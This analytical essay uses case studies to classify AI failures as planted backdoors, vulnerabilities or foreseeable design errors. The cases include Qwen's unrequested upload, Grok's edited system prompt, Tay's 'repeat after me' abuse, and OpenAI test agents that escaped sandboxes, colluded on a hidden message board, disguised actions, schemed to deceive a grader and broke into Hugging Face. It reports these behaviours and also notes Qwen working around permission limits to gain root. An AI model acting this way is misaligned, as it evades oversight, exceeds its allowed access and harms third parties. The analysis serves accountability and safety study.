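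Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the facts are independent, which isn't quite true. A planter careful enough to scatter the addresses would probably hide the trigger as well, so the table counts some of the evidence twice and 1.4% is too extreme an estimate.

Documents could change the result far more. Suppose somebody found an internal order to build the upload into the model, and that such a document is 1,000 times more likely to turn up if the behaviour was planted. The odds of planting would rise from 70 to 1 against to about 14 to 1 in favour, a probability of 93%. A practice task in Alibaba's training data with the same dummy string and a similar bucket would be strong evidence against planting. Alibaba could search its own files for that string, but outsiders can't.

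### Grok and the unauthorised change

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users who mention it on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began answering questions about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. The replies were public, so nobody had to reproduce the behaviour to establish what had happened.

xAI gave its explanation the next day. Somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt early on 14 May, it said, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

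Outsiders could check parts of this account. The remarks started suddenly and stopped within about a day, which fits an edited prompt much better than behaviour learned in training. Some of Grok's replies also mentioned an instruction from its creators to treat the claim as real. A chatbot can invent such an instruction, but the system prompt is part of the text it works from, so these replies were better evidence than a model's account of its own training would be. Anyone can now compare Grok's behaviour with the prompts that xAI publishes.

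The published prompts don't show who made the change or whether a manager had approved it, and outsiders can't be sure that xAI runs the prompts it publishes. xAI named nobody and described the edit only in general terms. It had given a similar explanation in February 2025, when Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and a senior engineer blamed a new employee. A second such incident makes it more believable that one person could change the prompt unchecked. It also gives more reason to suspect that xAI called the edit unauthorised because that suited the company, especially as Musk had himself made similar claims about South Africa.

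xAI's admission is better evidence that the edit was deliberate than that it was unauthorised. A company gains little by falsely confessing that somebody tampered with its product, so xAI is probably telling the truth about the deliberate edit. But calling the edit "unauthorised" moves the blame from the company to an unnamed person, and the only evidence for that part is xAI's word.

Even with a deliberate edit, this incident is better described as planted behaviour than as a backdoor in the usual sense. The remarks appeared in many kinds of conversation, nobody identified a particular trigger, and they gave nobody access to anything. Downloading a model's weights isn't always enough to investigate such an incident, because an instruction in the system prompt doesn't change them.

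### What moved each case

| Case | What outsiders could establish | What they could not | Best current reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Refusals come from the weights; code probably gets worse for some customers | Whether DeepSeek knew of or wanted the worse code | Deliberate political training, with insecure code as a likely side effect |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | The model can attempt an unrequested upload, and its destinations vary | Why uploads start, and what the training data contained | Probably an accident |
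| Grok | The remarks appeared and stopped suddenly | Who edited the prompt, and with whose approval | Deliberate edit, by xAI's own account |

The Grok case came closest to being settled, although it had the least technical investigation, because the company had access to the record of changes and issued a statement. Tests using 30,250 prompts and 64 replays could not settle the other cases. Similarly, leaked documents changed official attitudes to Dual_EC_DRBG more than mathematical analysis did.

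Experiments were still useful in the other two cases, mainly for ruling out simple explanations. CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, which ruled out a filter in DeepSeek's app, and Check Point's replays made a single fixed destination unlikely. Both kinds of test were possible because DeepSeek and Alibaba had published their weights. An outsider could not have restarted a model from the middle of a command if it were available only through a company's own service.

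The NTSB had the power to demand records after the crash in Tempe, but no independent investigator had that power in any of the three cases. DeepSeek could help by releasing its political training examples, Alibaba by releasing the results of a search for the dummy string, and xAI by releasing the edit and the log entry that shows who made it.

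## Was the system attacked, or was the failure foreseeable?

In some disputes, all sides agree that nobody planted the behaviour but disagree about whether to blame an attacker, the developer's design or the system's own unexpected conduct. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack for the failure of its chatbot Tay in 2016, while critics said the abuse was predictable. In July 2026, the developer's own system was the attacker when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face.

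### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. It imitated how young Americans talk online and was supposed to learn from its conversations. Users, some of whom organised on the message board 4chan, soon got it to praise Hitler and insult women. The easiest way was to write "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever came next. Some of its other offensive replies were not repetitions, so it may also have picked up language from users, which would be a form of data poisoning. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 90,000 tweets.

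Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post. Lee wrote that a coordinated attack by some users had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", but did not explain what the vulnerability was. Lee also wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this attack.

Tay meets most of the usual criteria for a vulnerability. Anyone could cause the behaviour on purpose and repeat it, and it harmed people other than the attacker. Strangers could decide what an account in Microsoft's name said to the public, although nobody stole data. Under Microsoft's later severity table, this would probably count as a content issue. The CVE definition fits better, since the attackers damaged the integrity of Tay's output and violated an obvious but unwritten policy.

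None of this shows whether Microsoft should have expected the abuse. The game developer Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, argued that designers have failed if they don't ask how people could use their product to hurt someone. There was also a recent precedent in Coca-Cola's February 2015 Twitter campaign, which automatically turned people's messages into cheerful pictures. The website Gawker used it to make Coca-Cola's account post passages from *Mein Kampf*. Precautions were also easy to take. Hobbyists who built Twitter bots already shared free lists of slurs for their programs to avoid. Such a list would have missed a lot, but removing Tay's ability to repeat strangers' words would have taken almost no effort.

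Microsoft's best defence was its experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that some 40 million people in China were using without a comparable scandal. However, Lee wrote that Microsoft had wondered how such a chatbot would do in a "radically different cultural environment". The company therefore knew that XiaoIce's record might not carry over to American Twitter.

Microsoft may have found the particular trick hard to predict, but it could have taken the precaution without predicting it. It had foreseen abuse in general, since it had prepared for many kinds. Tay therefore had a vulnerability that users attacked, and leaving it there was a foreseeable design error. Lee came close to conceding this when he described both an attack and an oversight.

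### A hacking test that got out

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack before it decides what safeguards they need. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a *flag*. Each agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for these tests, because it can't measure a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. The sandboxes were supposed to have no open internet access, but agents could install software through a server inside OpenAI's network. Many agents shared this server, which was connected to the outside.

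The fullest independent account of what happened is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used the shared server as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July the agents left more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. About 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

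The agents started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, then used weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to get further in. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied private code. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing.

### What the agents were after

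METR inferred the agents' apparent motive from their messages and from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the models' reasoning traces. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

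Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found a way to compute the flags without doing the tasks. But the published description of ExploitGym mentions a second check, on whether the agent used the intended weakness. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected to fail this check, so they looked for ways to deceive the grader. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had computed.

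The transcripts also show agents noting that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI quotes a few that declined, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

This evidence has some weaknesses. METR's team had too much text to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of it. METR warns that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents had disguised, although all the examples METR found were small tests. The conclusion about motive still seems sound, because messages and transcripts from hundreds of agents are consistent with the way the attack unfolded. METR's remit did not include judging whether OpenAI's safeguards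 were good enough, so its findings are only indirect evidence about whether the failure was foreseeable.

### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI's two accounts of the incident, both from 26 August, supply most of the evidence about warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left one another messages on the shared server during training, and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this in late May |
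| 26 to 27 June | Took administrator control of the server during a hacking test | Staff traced a security alert to the test and let it continue |
| 4 to 6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the intrusion, closed the route and wiped the server |
| 7 to 9 July | Built a new message board and got back onto the internet | Restarted the hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
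| 19 to 20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

The events between 27 June and 7 July are the strongest evidence that the failure was foreseeable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the first decision, when on-call staff judged that the test need not stop even though they knew agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network. A week later, OpenAI learned that agents had taken over the server. It fixed the flaw they had used and restarted the tests with a fresh copy of the same software, in which the agents then found another flaw.

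OpenAI also knew that models cheat on tests. *Reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, has been a familiar problem for at least a decade. OpenAI's own example is a boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The blogger thezvi argues in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that there had been months of sandbox escapes and warnings, some of them in OpenAI's published description of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI wasn't watching the test.

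The lack of monitoring is hard to defend. OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it was using this on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI switched off safeguards that block hacking because it needed to measure the model's full ability, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not have changed the model's score. Monitoring the tests would therefore have been a small burden under Learned Hand's formula.

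OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the version in use in August, by which time OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. The version available in early July might have done worse, but even an alert a few days late would have come before the actual response.

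### What counts against foreseeability

The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the server software, and OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox. It describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also called it "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. One of the people who carried out METR's investigation wrote an essay for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If a specialist in such risks was surprised, an ordinary careful developer might have been too.

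Some of the warnings are also clearer in hindsight. In May, agents in training had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a file, which now looks like an early version of what happened in July. OpenAI also found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It measured this trend only after the incident, so the finding is evidence of what the company could have discovered, not of what it knew. What people at the company did know was scattered. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the server failure in July were unaware of the message board and did not understand the significance of agents communicating.

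This last point helps explain the failure but is a weaker excuse for it, since a careful company makes sure that such reports reach the people who can stop a test. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its shorter summary, published the same day, says "should have", and only that wording is an admission of fault.

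Hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to investigate a grading rule that didn't exist, but the reasons for taking precautions were much simpler and didn't depend on that prediction. The useful precautions were to watch the test, stop it when agents broke out, and cut the server off from the internet. In May, it was still debatable whether a careful developer would have taken them. It is very hard to argue that the danger was still unforeseeable by 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the tests.

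The failure was not much less foreseeable because the flaws were unknown. Computer security experts expect complicated software to have unknown flaws, even though nobody can predict a particular one. OpenAI was also testing whether its models could find and exploit flaws, and had just seen them do so in this server.

### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

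IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the two claims in the 31-page complaint. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance because the possible harm outweighs the social value of testing unsafely. This weighing resembles Hand's comparison of risk and burden, but neither claim requires proof that a product was defective.

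California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the orders probably matter more.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 attacks, and only those that OpenAI knew about before the July break-in can count as warnings of it. One that might count happened in June, when OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's autumn disclosures that agents could disable monitoring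 and were becoming harder to supervise. Those disclosures support the case for a court order now, but they came too late to show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July.

Bonta also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a general warning that criminals may misuse AI is different from knowing that one's own test is leaking.

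OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* gives this some support, reporting that Anthropic and Meta made similar admissions about their own systems after July. But the reply could weaken an argument that the failure was unforeseeable, because OpenAI had good reason to guard against the problem if every major lab had identified it before July. If the other labs discovered it only afterwards, their admissions suggest that the whole industry had missed it, which helps OpenAI somewhat.

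No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK covered the suit in mid-November. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" the model. This is misleading because OpenAI never offered the research model to the public. The difference matters for foreseeability because a developer can control its own test but not what the public does with a product.

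### An attacker that nobody sent

The established categories cover much of the incident, but the agents' conduct is harder to classify. The flaws in the shared server and in Hugging Face's systems were ordinary vulnerabilities, regardless of who exploited them, and one of the server flaws now has a CVE identifier. On the evidence so far, restarting the tests without monitoring was a foreseeable design error.

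The behaviour wasn't a backdoor, because nobody planned it and nobody has identified a trigger for it. But OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. Like a natural backdoor, the behaviour therefore came from the developer's own training process without anyone intending it.

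There was no outside adversary. The 2019 list by Siva Kumar and colleagues puts reward hacking among the unintentional failures and reserves the intentional ones for cases with an active adversary. For OpenAI this was an unintentional failure, since its model was pursuing a score, but for Hugging Face it was an intrusion by a skilled and persistent attacker, and the defenders had to treat it as one. The same event can therefore be classified as either intentional or unintentional, depending on which company classifies it. NIST's broader idea of a "threat source" fits this event better because it doesn't require a human attacker.

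The schemes also assume that only people have intentions. The agents' transcripts contain plans, acknowledgements that the plans were out of bounds, and decisions to go ahead, which would be strong evidence of intent if a human employee had written them. Philosophers dispute whether a language model has intentions in the same sense, but classifying the failure doesn't require an answer. Intention matters to the term "backdoor" because a backdoor is behaviour that somebody deliberately put into the system, and an agent's plans don't show who, if anyone, did that.

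People who want to hold OpenAI responsible tend to object to describing the system as an attacker. The Wall Street Journal report *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as rejecting "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue" for a related reason. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Khlaaf says people confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system doing a task "it was directed and given access to do".

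Khlaaf is right that the agents were pursuing a test score, and METR's findings about motive support this. But that description fits the attack itself less well. As KQED put it, OpenAI told the models to hack, but it did not tell them to leave the test or break into another company, and their instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness. It seems possible to hold OpenAI responsible for something nobody asked the agents to do, just as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite. Under an old common-law rule, the owner's responsibility depended on whether they already knew the dog was inclined to bite. Applied to OpenAI, this rule makes the events of May and June relevant.

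Security engineers are also used to treating the software they run as hostile. Researchers study computer viruses in sandboxes because they assume the viruses will try to spread. A hacking test with the safeguards switched off calls for the same assumption, even if the company is testing its own product. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning that the models did not behave as their developer intended, as of security. That is a fair account of the causes, but a sandbox is meant to contain a model when its alignment fails.

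### The two cases compared

| Question | Tay | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone plant the behaviour? | No evidence that Microsoft did; users may have taught Tay some of it | No; training reinforced it by accident |
| Who carried out the attack? | Members of the public | The developer's own agents |
| What did they exploit? | Tay's readiness to repeat and imitate users | Flaws in a shared server, exposed credentials and flaws at Hugging Face |
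| Did they cross a security boundary? | Doubtful; they controlled what Tay said but took no data | Yes, at both companies |
| What warnings were there? | Abuse of other companies' automated accounts | Earlier break-outs, one of them in the same kind of test about two weeks before |
| Was a precaution available? | Yes; remove the repeat function and filter more | Yes; use the existing monitor, or stop the test |
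| What did the developer admit? | A "critical oversight" | That some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response |
| Which labels fit? | Vulnerability (with some doubt) and foreseeable design error | Vulnerabilities in the software; foreseeable design error in the test |

The case for foreseeability is stronger for the break-in at Hugging Face than for the abuse of Tay, even though the break-in was much stranger. OpenAI's warnings came from its own agents in its own network, some of them only days before the break-in, while Microsoft's came from other people's products.

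The cases also differ in who else can share the blame. Tay's users knew what they were doing, and Microsoft could fairly say that they behaved badly, though it should have expected them to. OpenAI has nobody comparable to blame. The nearest candidate is JFrog, which makes the server software, but a sandbox for testing hackers shouldn't depend on a single product having no flaws.

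## What depends on the label, and how should an undecided failure be recorded?

The label often determines who has to act after a failure. "Backdoor" tends to lead to a ban or a criminal investigation, "vulnerability" to a private report and a repair, and "design error" to a redesign, a recall or damages. But the response doesn't always depend on the label. A government can ban a product without finding that anybody planted a backdoor, and the cause doesn't matter under the new American reporting laws.

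### Prosecution, repair and recall

Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, it is a crime to send a program or command to a computer and intentionally damage it without authorisation, so a prosecutor has to prove intent. Davis Lu, a software developer, wrote code that would lock colleagues out of their employer's systems if the company disabled Lu's account. According to the US Department of Justice, Lu named the code "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of user accounts. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and the court imposed a four-year sentence. A behaviour trained into a model's weights has no such name, so a prosecutor in a similar case would probably need the poisoned files, messages or a witness to prove intent.

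Someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the vendor privately and publishes later. CERT/CC, for example, normally waits 45 days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended changes to this practice for machine learning. Patches for models often fix a vulnerability only partly and make the model worse, so CSET wants disclosures to concentrate on other protective measures. It wants reporters to inform users as well as vendors, because users will have to make more of the security decisions. It also recommends including a working exploit, because a model may be tailored to each user and it is hard to tell without an exploit whether a particular copy is affected. CSET thought that exploits against models were brittle and served more as warnings than as real threats, but it wrote that before EchoLeak, and that part of the advice is out of date.

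A reporter can follow this advice without knowing anyone's intent. But telling the vendor first makes sense only if the vendor is innocent. A vendor that planted the behaviour could use the time to delete its training records, which are the best evidence. A reporter who suspects this could contact an independent coordinator such as CERT/CC first, and keep an exact copy of the model.

Cohere tested Qwen on Friday 23 October 2026 and published its findings the following Monday, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). Three days is a very short disclosure period for an ordinary vulnerability. Publishing that quickly is easier to defend as a warning to users, because they were already running downloaded copies that Alibaba could not fix remotely.

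A recall doesn't depend on intent either. In February 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their driver-assistance software could let them roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla had added this behaviour deliberately and removed it with a software update. The regulator would presumably have wanted the same update if a supplier had caused the behaviour by poisoning the training data, because a recall depends on whether the car is dangerous. In much of the United States, though, damages depend on what the maker should have foreseen.

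### Why US agencies had to remove DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they have. Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order on 24 July, and it became public in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). It also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models. A contractor that finds such a product in its government work must report it within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

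DHS gave several grounds:

- **Chinese law.** IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that DHS pointed to DeepSeek's servers in China and the Chinese government's extensive access to private companies' infrastructure.
- **Data collection.** DeepSeek gathers personal information when people create accounts, and prompts from government staff could carry sensitive data to China.
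- **Possible malware.** The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* quotes the order's statement that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The research cited for this concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app.
- **Bad output.** The models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

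None of these shows that somebody planted a hidden behaviour. "May contain malware" only describes a possibility, and flaws in a phone app are not evidence about a model's weights.

DHS's concerns about data are strong grounds for banning DeepSeek's own app and website. But the order also covers tools that run a downloaded model on an American server, where those concerns don't obviously apply. For those tools, DHS has to rely mainly on its weakest grounds, possible malware and bad output. A defender of the order could argue that no agency can prove a set of weights is clean, and the work on undetectable backdoors supports this. The same argument applies to every vendor's models, so the decision depends on how far the government trusts the vendor. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

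The law behind the order doesn't require proof of wrongdoing. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law to the US government's 2017 ban on software from the Russian firm Kaspersky. A council of agencies assesses the risk and makes an unpublished recommendation. The company has 30 days to respond, and can appeal to a federal court within 60 days of being notified of an order. The parallel DeepSeek orders for defence and intelligence agencies give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

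A removal order is poor evidence that a product contains a backdoor. The DHS order names DeepSeek but no other Chinese model, not even Qwen, whose attempted upload looked much more like a backdoor.

### Incident reports that leave out the cause

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. California allows 15 days from discovery, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours from the point at which the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) lists what the report must contain, and California's list is the same:

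1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short and plain description
4. whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

Neither list has a field for the cause, anybody's intent or what the developer knew beforehand. That is sensible for a first report, because a developer will rarely know the cause within 72 hours. But under both laws a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more, and doesn't have to. The states will publish only anonymous, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Unless they ask for the cause, they can't count how many incidents came from a flaw that somebody planted.

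Few failures will reach these lists anyway. New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) uses the same definition as California. Tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer that finds a backdoor before it hurts anyone need not report it as tampering. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

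The remaining category is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which both laws define as a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The duty to report this harm therefore depends on foreseeability. A developer that reports harm in this category comes close to conceding that the risk was foreseeable, so a developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to argue that nothing reportable happened. This is an inference from the wording, and it is unclear how courts would read it. The reports are exempt from public records laws, which makes the concession less risky, but New York's office must consider passing them to the attorney general.

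SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's law uses the same definition, so it probably would not have covered the break-in either. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a rule would be easier to apply to an unexplained failure because it depends on what the system did rather than why.

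### Who gains from which label

Vendors have tended to blame someone else's deliberate act. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack for Tay's abusive output, and xAI blamed an unauthorised edit for Grok's remarks. Suspicion of a backdoor may benefit a competitor. The Vanguard USA repeats TechCrunch's observation that Cohere could gain if officials grow warier of free Chinese models. People seeking damages or court orders prefer "foreseeable", the word that California's attorney general used about OpenAI.

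It is well documented that these parties used these words, but the claim that they chose them for advantage is an inference, and a convenient description can also be true. Cohere's conduct is mixed evidence of this motive. It publicised an event it had seen once, but it did not accuse Alibaba of planting it, and its co-founder said he was not asking for full regulation of such models.

Calling a failure an "attack" can also put an insurance payout at risk. In 2017 the malware NotPetya disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Western governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military, and Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded hostile or warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. If the court had accepted the insurers' description, Merck would have lost hundreds of millions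 of dollars because of who the attacker was. A vendor with a similar policy might therefore prefer to call the same failure an accident.

### How existing schemes handle unknown intent

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled *The AI Risk Repository* at MIT from 43 earlier lists of AI risks. They coded each of 777 risks by entity (whether a human or an AI causes it), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). Each field also has the value "other", for descriptions that are ambiguous or don't specify an answer.

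| Field | Main values | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI 51%, human 34% | 15% |
| Intent | Unintentional 37%, intentional 35% | 27% |
| Timing | After deployment 65%, before deployment 10% | 24% |

Intent was the field that experts most often left unclear, though these are descriptions of possible risks, not investigated failures. "Other" is an accurate code for an undecided case, but it doesn't record which way the evidence points. One missing fact can also change all three fields. A coder might enter "AI", "unintentional" and "after deployment" if Qwen's upload was an accident of training, but "human", "intentional" and "before deployment" if an engineer at Alibaba planted it.

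The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, has a scheme that handles rival explanations better. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) separate *known* technical causes from *potential* ones and ask the person classifying an incident to attach the passages that support each choice. For the Qwen upload, an editor could leave the known cause blank and list tampered data and badly designed training tasks as potential causes. The scheme records technical causes but has no field for whether the developer should have anticipated them.

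*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems. The form covers the system's version, a description of the flaw, the policy it violates and enough detail to reproduce it. The paper also proposes a central body to pass reports to every affected developer, since one flaw often appears in several companies' models. Most of the form can be completed without a theory about the cause, but some of its further questions depend on whether a malicious actor was involved, which nobody could establish about Qwen.

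The OECD's incident monitor requires a category for each entry, and its software filed CrowdStrike's research on DeepSeek-R1 as an "incident", meaning harm that has occurred. The automatically written explanation in the entry, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, describes the exact intent and full consequences as speculative but treats the flawed code as realised harm, although CrowdStrike had written the prompts itself and no real customer had used the code. The entry also lists the Islamic State among the groups that received worse code. That detail supports the view that the bad code was a side effect of training, but the entry has no field for evidence about the cause.

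### A record for the Qwen upload

A better record would keep the three questions apart and give each answer its own level of confidence. This is how one might look in early December 2026:

| Field | Entry | Confidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | Asked for a detection rule, the model tried to upload a dummy string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. The sandbox blocked it. Cohere, a competitor, reported fewer than one such case in 100,000 calls. | High for the attempt, low for the rate | Large independent tests |
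| Exploitability | Nobody has shown that an outsider can cause an upload. An outsider might be able to receive one. | Low | Attempts to provoke uploads with planted text |
| Evidence of intent | For planting: the maker's own cloud, and a trace that ruled out using tools. Against: scattered addresses in replays, no clear trigger, no real data. | Moderate that it was an accident | An internal order, or a practice task with the same dummy string |
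| Developer's knowledge | Unknown before 26 October 2026. Public notice since then. | Low before, high after | Alibaba's test results and training records |

The exploitability entry is based on VentureBeat's finding that the Beijing bucket did not exist. If its name is still free, someone with an Alibaba Cloud account might be able to register it, open the bucket to uploads and collect whatever other copies of the model send there. Nobody appears to have tested this, but if it works, the behaviour would be a vulnerability even if it began as an accident.

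The first field should also have room for related observations. Constantin describes a separate offline test in which Qwen tried to create a temporary disk in memory without the necessary rights. When the system blocked this, the model used a Linux trick to make itself root, the user with full administrative powers. This has little bearing on an upload to Beijing, but it suggests a general tendency to work around restrictions, which someone deciding whether to run the model would want to know about.

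The evidence of intent may need updating as outsiders study the material. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* mentions a sceptic who examined the files Cohere released and was convinced that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but found no confirmation of a backdoor or deliberate concealment. The record needs a date for this evidence and for what the developer knew. Alibaba may have had no reason to expect the behaviour when it released the model in August, but it could hardly say the same about a model released next year.

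If an editor had filed the case only as a backdoor, readers would not have learned about the scattered addresses, which are the best evidence against that label. If it had been filed as a vulnerability, people would have been more likely to block the Beijing address and forget about the training data. Filing it as a design error would have treated the question of intent as settled before anyone outside Alibaba had seen that data. Filing it as "unknown" would have left out that the evidence favours an accident and that Alibaba has had notice since October.

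Users can act on the first field before the others are filled in. Anyone who runs the model can cut off its access to outside servers, which helps whether or not the upload was planned.

### The cost of more fields

More fields take longer to fill in and give people more to disagree about. If two coders independently agree on each of five fields 90% of the time, they will produce identical records only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Real agreement may be lower than 90%. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 users of CVSS, the standard severity scale for vulnerabilities. The scale divides severity into separate questions, and users answered some of them inconsistently even for common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey of 59 participants, 68% gave the same vulnerabilities a different severity rating than they had the first time.

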